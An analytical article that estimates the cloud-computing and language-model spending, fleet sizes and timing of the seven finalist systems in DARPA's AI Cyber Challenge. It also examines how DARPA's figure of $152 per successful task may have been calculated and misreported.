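Cloud companies rent out processing power in virtual CPUs (vCPUs), and on most Intel machines two vCPUs share one physical core. Kim and colleagues appear to use "cores" for what Azure counts as vCPUs, so their figures would be about half as large in physical cores.

A node is one rented virtual machine. Nodes in the final had from 32 to 192 cores, so a fleet of 100 nodes could have had from 3,200 to 19,200 cores. Spending tracks core-hours much more closely than node counts, where a core-hour is one core running for one hour. Renting 1,000 cores for an hour costs about the same as renting 100 similar cores for ten hours.

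An agent is usually a program that gives a language model a task, carries out the actions the model chooses, such as opening a file or running a test, and sends back the results until the task is finished. An agent needs very little processing power while it waits for the model to answer, so one machine can run a great many of them. The number of concurrent model requests, those still waiting for an answer, can be far smaller than the number of agents. Team Atlanta's 696,500 queries come to about 81 per minute over the round. If each took 30 seconds, about 40 were in progress at a time, on average.

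Estimating cost from the number of agents therefore also requires knowing which model they used, how long they ran and how many tokens they processed. *AI Cyber Challenge and Theori's RoboDuck* (Theori, 2025) describes a system that could ask a model for a one-word judgement on a possible bug for about $0.001, or have an agent investigate the same bug for about $0.50, roughly 500 times as much.

### How Atlantis divided its cloud budget

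Team Atlanta has published the most about how its system, Atlantis, spent its budget on machines. Atlantis first started the services that all challenges shared, including a web server to receive challenges and a program to collect logs. The team had reserved 20% of its $85,000 Azure budget for such overhead, which left $68,000 for the challenges.

When a challenge arrived, the web server started a manager program for it on a separate node. The manager compiled the software, identified its harnesses and set a cloud budget based on the money remaining and the number of challenges still to come. It then started other nodes that worked only on that challenge. Dedicated nodes cost more than shared ones would have, but a crash on one challenge could not stop work on the others.

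Kim and colleagues report that the plan provided about 1,500 cores for a full scan, which lasted 12 hours, and 3,000 for a delta scan, which lasted six:

1,500 cores × 12 hours = 3,000 cores × 6 hours = 18,000 core-hours

A delta scan thus had the same amount of computing as a full scan, in half the time.

The manager began with a fixed set of eight nodes, which had 352 cores in total. Three 64-core nodes ran the manager itself, the module that judged SARIF reports, and some shared tools. Five 32-core nodes ran the patching agents. If the planned totals include these nodes, they took up almost a quarter of the cores in a full scan and an eighth in a delta scan.

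The manager split the remaining capacity equally between two modules that searched for vulnerabilities. One was Atlantis-Multilang, which worked on both C and Java, and the other was Atlantis-C or Atlantis-Java, depending on the challenge. Each module would have had about 570 cores in a full scan and 1,320 in a delta scan.

Atlantis-C used up to 15 nodes regardless of the number of harnesses. For the other two modules, the manager calculated the budget per harness and chose node sizes to fit. In a full scan of Wireshark, which had 47 harnesses, Atlantis-Multilang's 570 cores would have come to about 12 per harness. Mongoose, a networking library, had only one harness, so the size of the node would have been the limit.

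After the competition, Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary fuzzers with 16 cores per harness, but only on harnesses known to lead to a planted vulnerability. The three runs, covering all 63 planted vulnerabilities, took 8,906 core-hours in total, about half of what Atlantis planned to use on a single challenge. The competing systems did not know which harnesses led to planted vulnerabilities, so they had to spread their computing across all of them.

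### The implied price of a core-hour

The plan also implies a price for computing. Using Kim and colleagues' count of 55 challenges:

$68,000 ÷ 55 ≈ $1,236 per challenge

$1,236 ÷ 18,000 core-hours ≈ $0.069 per core-hour

The result depends on how many challenges the team expected. lkmidas gives 60, as does *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the fourth-placed team's paper on its system. With 60 challenges, the price falls to 6.3 cents, and with DARPA's count of 53 it rises to 7.1 cents. The price is an average calculated from a plan with rounded numbers, not Azure's quoted price.

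At 18,000 core-hours each, 55 challenges would have used 990,000 core-hours. Team Atlanta spent $73,900 on Azure, $11,100 less than its budget. The round was shorter than the team had expected, which alone could have left about $6,900 of the overhead money unspent. The other $4,200 would then have been budgeted for challenges, enough for three or four of them at the planned rate. Kim and colleagues do not explain the difference.

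On that estimate, Atlantis used about 930,000 core-hours on challenges, or 94% of the plan, an average of 6,500 cores over the round. If overhead had cost its full $17,000, the figures would be about 830,000 core-hours and 5,800 cores. The published Azure figure does not separate overhead from work on challenges, so it does not show which estimate is closer.

The number of cores would have varied widely. Up to eight challenges could be active at once, and eight delta scans at 3,000 cores each would have needed 24,000. Azure's quota allowed the team to run at most 57,500 vCPUs at once for this work. Running all of them would have cost almost $4,000 an hour, at 6.9 cents per core-hour, and used up the whole Azure budget in less than a day.

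### Spending limits for each module

Team Atlanta explains that each of Atlantis's model keys had a spending limit covering one module's work on one challenge. If the model budget had been spread evenly over 55 challenges, each of the two search modules would have had $337.50 per challenge. A search module that kept repeating a useless query could then have wasted that amount, but not the money for patching or for the next challenge.

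Atlantis also limited the patching module's work by removing duplicate crashes before requesting patches and accepting at most ten patch requests for each combination of harness and sanitizer. A sanitizer adds checks to a program during compilation so that errors such as reading past the end of a buffer cause a visible crash.

Team Atlanta spent an average of about $535 per challenge on models, well below the $900 available. Time was sometimes the tighter limit. Atlantis gave its patching agents 30 minutes per vulnerability, and Zhang and colleagues describe a Wireshark flaw for which compiling the program took most of that time. One agent could repair the flaw under laboratory conditions but did not have enough time in the final, and a larger model budget would not have helped.

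### Rate limits as a second ceiling

Model companies also limit how many requests and tokens a customer can use per minute, so a team with plenty of money left could still have to wait. Kim and colleagues found the usual limits from OpenAI (10,000 requests and 30 million tokens a minute) and Google (2,000 requests and 8 million tokens) high enough, but Anthropic's (200,000 input tokens and 80,000 output tokens) too low.

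A rate limit also caps spending. At the mid-2025 prices for Claude Sonnet 4, the most a team could have spent on that model under Anthropic's usual limits was:

0.2 × $3 + 0.08 × $15 = $1.80 per minute

Over 143 hours, this comes to about $15,400. Buttercup sent far more input than it received in output, so it would have reached the input limit first and could have spent only about $6,000. Trail of Bits actually spent $20,600 on Anthropic models.

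The organisers negotiated higher rate limits for Sonnet 4, of 1.5 million input tokens and 275,000 output tokens a minute, which allowed a team to spend up to about $520 an hour. A team using only Sonnet 4 at full speed would have spent its $50,000 in 97 hours, or in about 24 hours if it also used Claude Opus 4 at full speed. With the higher limits, the budget rather than the rate limit determined how much a team could use these two models over the whole round, although short bursts of activity could still reach the limit.

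The change helped more with some models than with others. FuzzingBrain used five models to search for vulnerabilities, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was limited to only 125,000 input tokens a minute.

Atlantis divided the higher limits among its modules. The figures below are tokens per minute, with input and output combined.

| Module | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis-Multilang | 1,125,000 | 300,000 |
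| Atlantis-C | 375,000 | 750,000 |
| Atlantis-Java | 375,000 | 750,000 |
| Atlantis-Patch | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Sum of module limits | 2,175,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Anthropic's limit | 1,775,000 | 1,050,000 |

Kim and colleagues say these limits stopped any one module from using up the shared allowance. No module could take more than 63% of the Sonnet 4 allowance or 71% of the Opus 4 allowance. But the module limits add up to more than Anthropic allowed, and to exactly twice as much for Opus 4, so several modules busy at the same time could still have reached Anthropic's limit together. Setting the limits this high let a busy module use capacity that the others did not need.

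Other teams handled the same problem differently. 42-b3yond-6ug reached its rate limits in the second exhibition round and, according to lkmidas, then had to consider how many copies of its model-based components could run at once. FuzzingBrain moved to the next model on a list whenever one was unavailable. Theori's scheduler made agents wait for access to the models. In each case, starting more agents would not necessarily have produced more model requests.

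The software that passed requests to the models could also become a bottleneck. Team Atlanta used LiteLLM for this and recalls often having to restart it because it could not keep up.

### FuzzingBrain's thousands of agents

Sheng and colleagues describe the size of their fleet in more detail than any team except Team Atlanta. FuzzingBrain used about 100 virtual machines, each with 32 to 192 cores and running between 100 and 10,000 threads at once. A thread is a sequence of instructions that a computer can run alongside others. The total could therefore have been anywhere from about 10,000 to a million threads, but many of them could have been fuzzing, compiling or waiting.

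FuzzingBrain's agents multiplied quickly because it treated each pairing of a harness and a sanitizer as a separate fuzzer. Wireshark's 47 harnesses and three sanitizers would give 141 fuzzers. For a full scan of C code, FuzzingBrain ran three model-based search strategies, each as a separate process for every fuzzer, which would make 423 processes for this one challenge. Once it found a vulnerability, a single machine could run another 20 to 30 processes to patch it.

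In one exhibition round, this approach used up the team's OpenAI credits. Sheng and colleagues found that much of the money had gone to fuzzers that could not reach the vulnerable code, no matter how well the model performed. For the final, they turned off one sanitizer for all projects and a second for projects with more than ten harnesses, which would cut the Wireshark total from 423 processes to 141. They also limited each worker's model-based search to 60 minutes, or 45 if another fuzzer had already produced a PoV.

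Even with these cuts, eight challenges as large as Wireshark could have had more than 1,100 search processes running at once, so the claim of thousands of agents is plausible for busy periods. But there could not have been thousands of model requests in progress throughout the round. Kim and colleagues count 122,900 queries for FuzzingBrain. If each took a minute, that would keep 1,000 requests in progress for only about two hours. Some calls are missing from the usage records, but the team's spending leads to a similar conclusion. At four cents per query, roughly the average for all seven teams, its $12,200 would have paid for about five hours with 1,000 requests in progress.

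FuzzingBrain used language models for nearly all the vulnerabilities it found in the exhibition rounds, yet in the final its team spent five times as much on Azure as on models. The time limits help explain the difference. Model-based search on a fuzzer lasted at most an hour, while conventional fuzzing could continue for half the challenge, or three hours in a delta scan and six in a full scan. Patching also needed processors, because the system had to rebuild the software to test each attempt.

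At Atlantis's implied price, FuzzingBrain's $63,200 of Azure spending would have bought 920,000 core-hours, or about 64 cores for each of 100 machines running the whole round. Machines with 192 cores each would have cost about $189,000, more than twice the Azure budget. Most of the machines were therefore probably near the small end of the range, unless they ran for only part of the round.

### RoboDuck's agent pipeline

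Theori's RoboDuck also ran thousands of workers at once, but a single Python program started and managed them all. Heavy work such as fuzzing and compiling ran on a fixed group of other machines. Theori chose a fixed group to keep costs predictable and avoid waiting for new machines to start. However, a team pays for such machines even when they are idle.

RoboDuck began with many possible bugs and used cheap checks to choose which ones to investigate further. Some reports came from language models that read the code, and others came from Infer, a program that inspects code without running it. About 99.9% of Infer's reports were false alarms under Theori's settings. Another model then scored every report, at about $0.001 per report, and agents investigated only the top 20%, at about $0.50 per report, up to a spending limit for each challenge.

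Scoring 10,000 reports would cost $10. Investigating the top 2,000 would cost $1,000, and investigating all 10,000 would cost $5,000. Theori spent $11,500 on models in the entire final, so RoboDuck cannot have investigated 2,000 reports on many challenges.

When a report passed both checks, RoboDuck started three agents that each tried to write a PoV, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. It stopped the other two as soon as one succeeded. It also started work on a patch without waiting for a PoV. Theori accepted the extra cost because faster answers earned more points. Running three agents could cost up to three times as much as running one, but less if one succeeded early.

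Theori warns in the README of its public code repository, aixcc-afc-archive, that RoboDuck "can easily spend $1,000 or more in under an hour". This is possible with the settings from the final, which assumed a large model budget. Theori actually spent $11,500 on models in the final, an average of about $80 an hour over 143 hours. At $1,000 an hour, that money would have lasted less than 12 hours.

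The README also explains that whoever installs RoboDuck chooses how many machines to use for fuzzing and how many for building software and other work. Its sample command sets both numbers to zero and runs everything on one machine. The README does not give the numbers Theori used in the final.

### The systems built around fuzzing

In Buttercup, Trail of Bits used language models mainly to write starting inputs for conventional fuzzers and to create patches. According to Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, the team designed the system to run at "massive scale". The talk gives no exact figure, but it says Buttercup's scale was similar to that of Lacrosse, which ran 300 to 500 fuzzing agents. This suggests that Buttercup ran several hundred fuzzing workers, but doesn't show how large their machines were or how long they ran.

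Buttercup's patching component also had agents in the sense of specialized roles. Zhang and colleagues describe separate agents for finding the cause of a flaw, writing a patch, collecting relevant code and learning from failed attempts. The system could run several copies of each, so the number of roles doesn't show the size of the fleet.

The best-known number for Shellphish's system, Artiphishell, has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues count 53 components but don't give the number of machines. A custom platform started components when needed, so each could be idle or have many copies running. Shellphish's $54,900 Azure bill, the third highest, suggests that the system used many machines. One component, Grammar Guy, used a language model to write descriptions of valid input so that fuzzers could get further into a program. Trail of Bits expected Grammar Guy to take a sizeable part of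 Shellphish's model budget, but the team spent only $2,900 on all models.

lkmidas says that BugBuster, 42-b3yond-6ug's system, had three kinds of fuzzers, ran on nodes with 32 cores and could add copies of busy components as the number of challenges rose. The team added this automatic scaling after the second exhibition round, having started with a fixed number of copies. lkmidas does not say how many nodes it used in the final. At 6.9 cents per core-hour, its $38,700 Azure bill would have kept at most about 120 such nodes running for the whole round.

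Lacrosse ran 300 to 500 agents, a number reported only in Trail of Bits' account of the interview. The agents all ran the same code, and each could take on any kind of task. A central program called Optimus Zero set their priorities. Lacrosse used language models to describe crashes, write patches and judge SARIF reports, and its patching component tried cheaper models before expensive ones. Lacrosse's 70,700 queries cost less than one cent each on average, compared with about ten cents for FuzzingBrain, although FuzzingBrain's average is too high because of the missing records.

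### Comparing the fleets

Azure spending allows a rough comparison of the seven systems, including those with no published fleet size. The last two columns below show how many core-hours each team could have bought at Atlantis's implied price for what it spent, and how many cores that would have kept running for 143 hours.

| System | Published scale | Azure spend | Core-hours at 6.9 cents | Average cores |
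|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 1,500 cores per full scan, 3,000 per delta scan (planned) | $73,900 | 1,076,000 | 7,500 |
| Buttercup | Similar to Lacrosse's 300–500 fuzzing agents | $18,500 | 269,000 | 1,900 |
| RoboDuck | Thousands of workers; number of machines not given | $20,300 | 296,000 | 2,100 |
| FuzzingBrain | About 100 machines; thousands of agents | $63,200 | 920,000 | 6,400 |
| Artiphishell | 53 components; number of machines not given | $54,900 | 799,000 | 5,600 |
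| BugBuster | 32-core nodes; number not given | $38,700 | 563,000 | 3,900 |
| Lacrosse | 300–500 fuzzing agents | $7,100 | 103,000 | 700 |

These estimates count the whole Azure bill as spending on processors, although some of it went on storage, networking and other services. For Atlantis, this method gives a total about 16% higher than the estimate of 930,000 core-hours for its work on challenges. Other teams may also have paid more or less per core, since they chose different kinds of machines.

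FuzzingBrain and RoboDuck both had thousands of agents or workers, but FuzzingBrain's Azure bill was three times as large. Buttercup and Lacrosse supposedly had similar numbers of fuzzing workers, yet Buttercup's Azure bill was more than twice Lacrosse's. Running time could explain some of these differences, because several systems stopped working before the end. If Buttercup's machines had run for only half the round, for example, the same $18,500 would have paid for about 3,800 cores instead of 1,900.

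## Hours per challenge and hours of running

The estimates of average cores assume that every system ran for the whole round, but three of the seven stopped early. Four lengths of time are easy to confuse. Two are public: the window allowed for each challenge and the length of the round. No team has published the third, the hours its system spent working. The fourth, the time a system took to produce a result, has to be worked out from scores and submission records.

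### Windows and the length of the round

Under DARPA's rules, a full scan lasted 12 hours and a delta scan lasted six, and the competition server would reject anything sent after that. In the semi-final, the four-hour challenges came one after another, as lkmidas recalls.

The windows became much shorter over the exhibition rounds. Kim and colleagues list 48 hours for a delta scan in the first round, then eight hours for a delta scan and 24 for a full scan in the second. The third round used the same windows as the final. The number of challenges that could be open at once rose from two to four and then to eight. Trail of Bits had expected longer windows than in the semi-final, to allow more fuzzing and more thorough testing of patches. In the end, a delta scan had only two hours more than a semi-final challenge, and could be sharing machines with up to seven other challenges.

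The scored round lasted 142.7 hours, or just under six days. Zhang and colleagues divide it into seven phases, each a separate period in which the organisers released challenges.

### Challenge-hours

Adding up the windows of the 48 challenges with harnesses gives the total time allowed:

16 full scans × 12 hours = 192 challenge-hours

32 delta scans × 6 hours = 192 challenge-hours

192 + 192 = 384 challenge-hours

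384 ÷ 142.7 hours ≈ 2.7 challenges open at a time

If the five unscored challenges had similar windows, counting them would raise the average number of challenges open at once to about three. Even then, the organisers used only about a third of the capacity allowed by the limit of eight. If eight challenges had always been open, the 48 windows would have fitted into two days.

The load was also very uneven. Zhang and colleagues list the phase of each planted vulnerability and each real-world one found, which is enough to match 38 of the 48 challenges to a phase.

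| Phase | Challenges | Challenge-hours | Planted vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 24 | 4 |
| 2 | 23 | 186 | 43 |
| 3 | 2 | 24 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 48 | 7 |
| Phase unknown | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Total | 48 | 384 | 63 |

Phase 2 had almost half of all the challenge-hours and more than two thirds of the planted vulnerabilities. Its 23 known challenges, run eight at a time, needed at least 24 hours. The study's text places the Shadowsocks-libev and systemd challenges in phases 3 to 7, but its lists of planted vulnerabilities, real-world finds and SARIF reports all put them in phase 2. The table follows the lists, so if the text is right, nine of the planted vulnerabilities came later than shown.

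Challenge-hours measure the time the rules allowed, but a system could work for much less. It might crash while compiling the program or stop a search after an hour. It could also use very different amounts of computing in the same number of hours. For example, the plan for Atlantis assigned twice as many cores to a delta scan as to a full scan.

A system could keep working on a challenge after its window had closed. Zhang and colleagues found that RoboDuck was still reporting language-model activity on phase 1 challenges during phase 3. The four challenges known to belong to phase 1 were all delta scans with six-hour windows, which had closed long before. Any model calls it was still making on them cost money but could not earn points.

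Dividing a team's spending by the 384 challenge-hours therefore does not give the hourly cost of running its system. Lacrosse, for example, spent about $18 on cloud computing per challenge-hour but was inactive for most of the round.

### When results arrived

Zhang and colleagues measured how far into the window each submission came. The last two columns show their averages converted to time since the challenge opened.

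| Submission | Number | Average share of window used | In a delta scan | In a full scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoV | 2,519 | 25.0% | 1 h 30 min | 3 h |
| Patch | 283 | 23.8% | 1 h 26 min | 2 h 51 min |
| Bundle | 99 | 35.8% | 2 h 9 min | 4 h 18 min |

SARIF assessments averaged 5.6%, probably counted from when the organisers sent the report. Bundles came later because they depended on earlier submissions and because teams could revise them until the deadline without directly losing points.

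On average, patches came slightly earlier than PoVs, even though most systems needed a PoV before they could write a patch. This is probably because the PoV average includes many duplicates, submitted after a system had first proved the flaw. Only 203 of the 2,519 PoVs counted as finds, and Lacrosse sent nearly half of the total, including more than 1,200 for one flaw.

The official scores are a better measure, because points fell steadily as time passed. Team Atlanta's 43 PoVs would have earned 86 points if Atlantis had sent them all immediately. According to the score breakdown that Carney presented, they earned 79.71 before the accuracy multiplier, or 92.7% of the maximum. A PoV lost half its points over the full window, so a loss of 7.3% means that scoring PoVs arrived, on average, 14.6% of the way through the window. The same calculation works for patches, if each scoring patch earned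 points once.

| Team | Scoring PoVs | Average share of window used | Scoring patches | Average share of window used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 15% | 31 | 16% |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 13% | 19 | 22% |
| Theori | 34 | 29% | 20 | 16% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 4% | 14 | 15% |
| Shellphish | 28 | 29% | 11 | 35% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 28% | 3 | 42% |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 32% | 1 | 19% |
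| All seven | 203 | 20% | 99 | 20% |

FuzzingBrain was by far the quickest to prove flaws. It took an average of 4% of the scan time, which is about 15 minutes in a delta scan or 31 in a full scan, and Carney gave the team an award for scoring less than five minutes into a task. These figures may be too high for systems that sent several PoVs for the same flaw, because only the last one scored.

Some of the delay in patching was deliberate, so a patch could be ready well before the organisers received it. Shellphish's system held patches for at least an hour so that it could choose the smallest set that fixed every known crash, and 42-b3yond-6ug's system made this choice once an hour. Three systems could submit patches without a PoV but delayed these patches to reduce the risk of a penalty. RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes, FuzzingBrain waited until halfway through the window, and Lacrosse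 waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.

### DARPA's average of 45 minutes

DARPA's best-known figure for speed is an average of 45 minutes to patch, down from two hours in the semi-final. Carney's slides label it "Avg. Time to patch" and list it with the results for planted vulnerabilities. DARPA's announcement says that teams "submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes". In DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), Kathleen Fisher, director of the agency's Information Innovation Office, had just been talking about real-world flaws when she said it took "45 minutes on average to find, to patch a vulnerability". Axios repeated the number without defining it.

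None of these sources specifies when timing starts or which patches the average covers. Timing could start when the challenge opens, when the system finds the vulnerability, or when it begins writing the patch. The average could cover every patch, only those that scored, or only the fastest patch for each vulnerability.

The average scoring patch came 20% of the way through its challenge's window. That is at least 72 minutes, the figure if every one of these patches came from a six-hour delta scan, and some came from full scans. If half came from full scans, and the timing was similar in both kinds of scan, the average would be about 1 hour 50 minutes. The 45-minute figure therefore can't be the average time from a challenge opening to a scoring patch. Using all 283 patches widens the gap.

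Leaving out patches for real-world flaws is unlikely to bring the average down to 45 minutes, because some of the planted flaws that systems patched were in full scans. It is more plausible that the time is measured from when the system proves the flaw. Buttercup's average scoring patch came about 10 percentage points later in the window than its average scoring PoV, or 36 minutes later in a delta scan and 71 in a full scan. But Buttercup did not patch every flaw it found, so the two averages cover different sets of flaws. The average could also be close to 45 minutes if it includes only the fastest patch for each vulnerability.

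The time needed for a patch also depends heavily on the program. Zhang and colleagues compiled each challenge on a 128-core machine, which took 16 seconds for one version of Mongoose and 492 seconds for the full scan of Wireshark. At that speed, a system on similar hardware could build Wireshark only five times in 45 minutes, even without running any tests. Team Atlanta reports that checking a patch for the web server nginx took more than ten minutes, and that such delays limited how many patching agents it could use.

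The comparison with the semi-final has other problems. The semi-final average of two hours was half of the four-hour window, so slower patches could not have raised it very far. Systems in the semi-final also had to prove a flaw themselves before their patch for it could count, a rule the organisers dropped for the final. The final's budgets were much larger, and the models were a year newer. Patching may well have become faster, but the fall from two hours to 45 minutes does not measure by how much.

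### Systems that stopped

lkmidas writes that the worst outcome for 42-b3yond-6ug would have been its system failing two or three days into the round. Something like this happened to three of its rivals. According to Zhang and colleagues, Trail of Bits' Buttercup stopped after phase 3 and Theori's RoboDuck after phase 4. Lacrosse's system scored only in the early phases. The node that ran its central scheduler ran out of memory, and the system never recovered.

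The causes of the first two failures are less certain, because the systems were complex and their telemetry was incomplete. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the full scan of Wireshark in phase 3 was responsible. Its 47 compiled harnesses took up 20.9 GB each, or about 1 TB in total, which could have filled the disks of a system that did not manage its storage carefully. RoboDuck also did not clean up after phase 1, which may have made the problem worse.

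According to the phase lists, nine of the 63 planted vulnerabilities appeared after phase 3 and eight after phase 4. Most had therefore already appeared when Buttercup and RoboDuck stopped, although the two systems may have been failing earlier.

Atlantis kept running but failed on both challenges based on Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files. The only telemetry from those challenges was the regular signal that the system was still on. The two challenges contained seven planted vulnerabilities, almost a third of the Java total.

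### How a stoppage changes the bill

When a system stops making model calls, its LLM bill stops growing, but its cloud bill may not. Idle machines still cost money, and the teams could not switch them off because they were locked out of their systems.

RoboDuck used a fixed group of machines. If its $20,300 Azure bill built up evenly over the whole round, the machines cost about $3,400 a day, including the days after RoboDuck stopped. No source shows whether Buttercup's or Lacrosse's machines kept running.

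The stoppage probably accounts for part of Buttercup's low spending, which Trail of Bits pointed out in its DEF CON talk. Between 60 and 150 of the 384 challenge-hours fell after phase 3, depending on when the ten unplaced challenges arrived. If Buttercup had kept spending on models at the same rate per challenge-hour, its LLM bill would have been $25,000 to $35,000 instead of $21,100.

The effect on Buttercup's total depends on whether its machines kept running after it stopped. If they ran to the end, the Azure bill would have stayed at $18,500, and the total would have been between $43,500 and $53,100. If they shut down when Buttercup stopped, the Azure bill would have grown too, and the total could have reached $65,000. By the same method, RoboDuck's total would have been between $33,700 and $38,700 instead of $31,800, with its Azure bill unchanged. These are rough estimates, since a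 large program such as Wireshark could cost far more per hour than a small one.

The three systems that shut down early also had the three lowest Azure bills, averaging $15,300. The other four, for which Zhang and colleagues report no early shutdown, averaged $57,700. Early shutdowns could explain part of this difference, but so could smaller fleets of machines. RoboDuck's use of a fixed set of machines suggests that fleet size mattered.

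Atlantis's failure on Apache POI would have had the opposite effect on its costs. At the planned rate of about $1,236 of cloud computing per challenge, Atlantis could have spent up to $2,500 on the two challenges without producing anything.

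## Cost per successful task: the $152 figure

DARPA summarized the cost of the final as an average of about $152 per successful task. Carney presented the figure on its own slide at the award ceremony, labelled "cost per task success", and defined a task as a PoV, a patch, a SARIF assessment or a bundle. The figure is therefore the average cost of a successful submission of any of these types. Some news reports wrongly presented it as the cost of finding or repairing a vulnerability.

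### How a cost per task became a cost per fix

DARPA's announcement gives about $152 "per competition task" but omits the definition of "task." DARPA's rules and lkmidas also use the word for a whole challenge sent to a system. The $152 figure cannot be based on that meaning, because seven systems working on 53 challenges make 371 attempts, and dividing the teams' total spending of $359,000 by 371 gives about $968 per attempt.

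Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) kept the word "successfully" but did not define a task, and said the figure was well below the cost of human labour. Sabin (2025), in *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*, an Axios newsletter, called it "a sharp discount" on what security teams pay now. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* made the strongest claim, in a heading about faster patching "at $152 Per Fix", but the article itself correctly describes the figure as a cost per completed task.

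Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* defined a task correctly except for leaving out SARIF assessments. But it then compared the $152 with the 6 to 40 hours of engineering work that a vulnerability can take, which would cost $600 to $4,000 at an assumed $100 per hour. This compares the cost of one submission with the cost of dealing with a whole vulnerability.

### Several successes from one vulnerability

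For example, a complete answer to the planted FreeRDP overflow used all four types of submission, so it counted as four successes for one flaw and would cost $608 at $152 each. Most flaws had no SARIF report, so a complete answer counted as three successes, or $456. If all seven systems had answered the FreeRDP challenge in full, DARPA could have counted 28 successes for a single flaw.

Some successes involved no vulnerability, because correctly rejecting a false SARIF report counted as one. A single patch that repaired all five Shadowsocks-libev overflows counted as only one success.

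### Working back to the division

No public DARPA source shows how the organisers arrived at $152, so any reconstruction is an inference. Carney's slides give total spending, LLM spending and the average, but not the number of successes. In DARPA's podcast, Fisher repeated the figure as a cost "per successful task" without explaining it, and ARPA-H copied the announcement's wording. Zhang and colleagues, who include organiser staff, do not use the figure.

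The obvious starting point is total spending:

$359,000 ÷ $152 ≈ 2,362 successes

Given rounding, the two published numbers are consistent with about 2,350 to 2,370 successes, but the submission records in Zhang and colleagues' study contain far fewer distinct ones.

| Type | All submissions | Counted towards accuracy | Correct, without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoV | 2,519 | 241 | 203 |
| Patch | 283 | 202 | 99 |
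| SARIF assessment | 48 | 48 | 38 |
| Bundle | 99 | 99 | 91 |
| Total | 2,949 | 590 | 431 |

The middle column leaves out submissions that neither helped nor hurt a team's accuracy. Nearly all of these were PoVs, mostly duplicates. The 81 omitted patches probably built correctly but failed the functional tests, which the rules treated as neutral. The count of 38 correct SARIF assessments comes from the study's report-by-report results, because its accuracy percentages for three teams do not match its counts.

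Dividing all spending by the 431 correct submissions gives about $833 each, more than five times DARPA's figure of $152. Averaging the teams' individual costs would still give more than $152, because even Theori, the team with the lowest cost, spent about $418 per correct submission. DARPA must have counted more successes or less spending.

| Denominator | Number | All spending ($359,000) | LLM spending only ($82,000) |
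|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, without duplicates | 431 | $833 | $190 |
| Counted towards accuracy, right or wrong | 590 | $608 | $139 |
| Correct, with duplicate PoVs (at most) | 2,709 | $133 | $30 |
| All submissions | 2,949 | $122 | $28 |
| Number needed to give $152 | – | 2,362 | 539 |

### If DARPA counted duplicates

A count of successes in the organisers' records could easily have included duplicates. Under DARPA's rules, the competition server automatically marked each complete submission positive or negative, and the organisers did not work out which PoVs exposed the same flaw until after the round. A total of the positive results would therefore have included every working duplicate.

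Only 38 of the 2,519 PoVs are marked as failures in the study's figures, so up to 2,481 could have worked. Adding the correct patches, SARIF assessments and bundles gives 2,709 successes at $133 each. That is about 350 more successes than the $152 figure implies, so the explanation fits roughly but not exactly. Some PoVs may have been neutral for other reasons, such as exposing a fault in the harness rather than the program, and the organisers' August data may also have been incomplete.

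One of Carney's awards supports it. Lacrosse received the "Professional Assassin" award for a PoV success rate above 95%. Excluding duplicates, Lacrosse had only one PoV, which was correct, and "above 95%" would be an odd way to describe one out of one. Team Atlanta also had a perfect record, with 43 PoVs. The award makes more sense if the organisers calculated the rate from all of Lacrosse's PoVs, including the more than 1,200 it sent for a single flaw.

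If those PoVs are in the $152 average, they account for about half of all the successes behind it. Lacrosse spent $7,800 in the whole round, or about $6.50 for each of them. Removing them and Lacrosse's spending would roughly double the average:

($359,000 − $7,800) ÷ (2,362 − 1,200) ≈ $302

The last-place team's repeated proofs of the same flaw would then have halved the headline cost per successful task. About 90% of the successes would be PoVs and only 4% would be scoring patches, so "$152 per fix" would be an especially poor description.

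### If DARPA divided only the model spending

The organisers may instead have left out cloud computing. Dividing $82,000 of LLM spending by $152 gives about 540 successes, which is much closer to the 431 correct submissions but still over 100 too many.

Patches could account for the gap. The study counts 202 patches towards accuracy but only 99 as correct. The other 103 include patches that did not repair any known flaw and surplus patches for flaws the team had already repaired. Many of these probably passed the automated checks, since every finalist checked that its patches built before submitting them. If DARPA counted all 202 as successes, there would be 534 successes at an average of $154 each. Seven of the eight incorrect bundles failed only because of a bad patch. Adding those seven would bring the total to 541 and the average to $152.

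An exact match is weaker evidence than it looks, because these counts can be combined in many ways and one of them was likely to land near $152. This combination also works only if DARPA removed duplicate PoVs but kept surplus and ineffective patches. It leaves out 77% of what the teams spent, even though the announcement says that teams "spent about $152 per competition task" and Carney had just presented the combined total for computing and models.

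The explanation that duplicates were counted therefore seems somewhat more likely, mainly because it uses DARPA's published total and because of the Lacrosse award, but neither explanation is certain. If DARPA left out cloud computing, including it would bring the cost of the same 540 successes to about $665 each.

The organisers' submission log would show whether the $152 figure covers all spending or only LLM spending, if it lists each submission's team, type and automated result, and whether it was later ruled a duplicate. A total near 2,360 successful tasks would point to all spending, and one near 540 to LLM spending alone. In March 2026, AIxCC's *Data Explorer*, the page intended for this data, was still marked "Coming soon". DARPA could also answer the question by publishing the number of tasks it divided by.

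### The comparison with bug bounties

DARPA presented the $152 as evidence that the systems could produce bug reports and patches "for a fraction of the cost of traditional methods". It then said that bug bounties, which software companies and projects pay to outside researchers who report flaws, range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. MeriTalk made the comparison explicit, calling $152 significantly less than bounties that "can run into the thousands".

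The comparison is valid only if the two amounts pay for the same work, include the same costs, relate to flaws of similar difficulty and leave people the same amount of checking.

The clearest difference is the unit. A bounty programme normally pays only the first person to report a flaw, while DARPA's figure covers one submission of any of the four types. If it includes duplicates, about four fifths of the successes were repeat PoVs that would have earned no bounty. Removing each system's own duplicates would still leave overlap between the seven systems, whose 203 finds covered only about 79 distinct vulnerabilities, 54 planted and 25 real.

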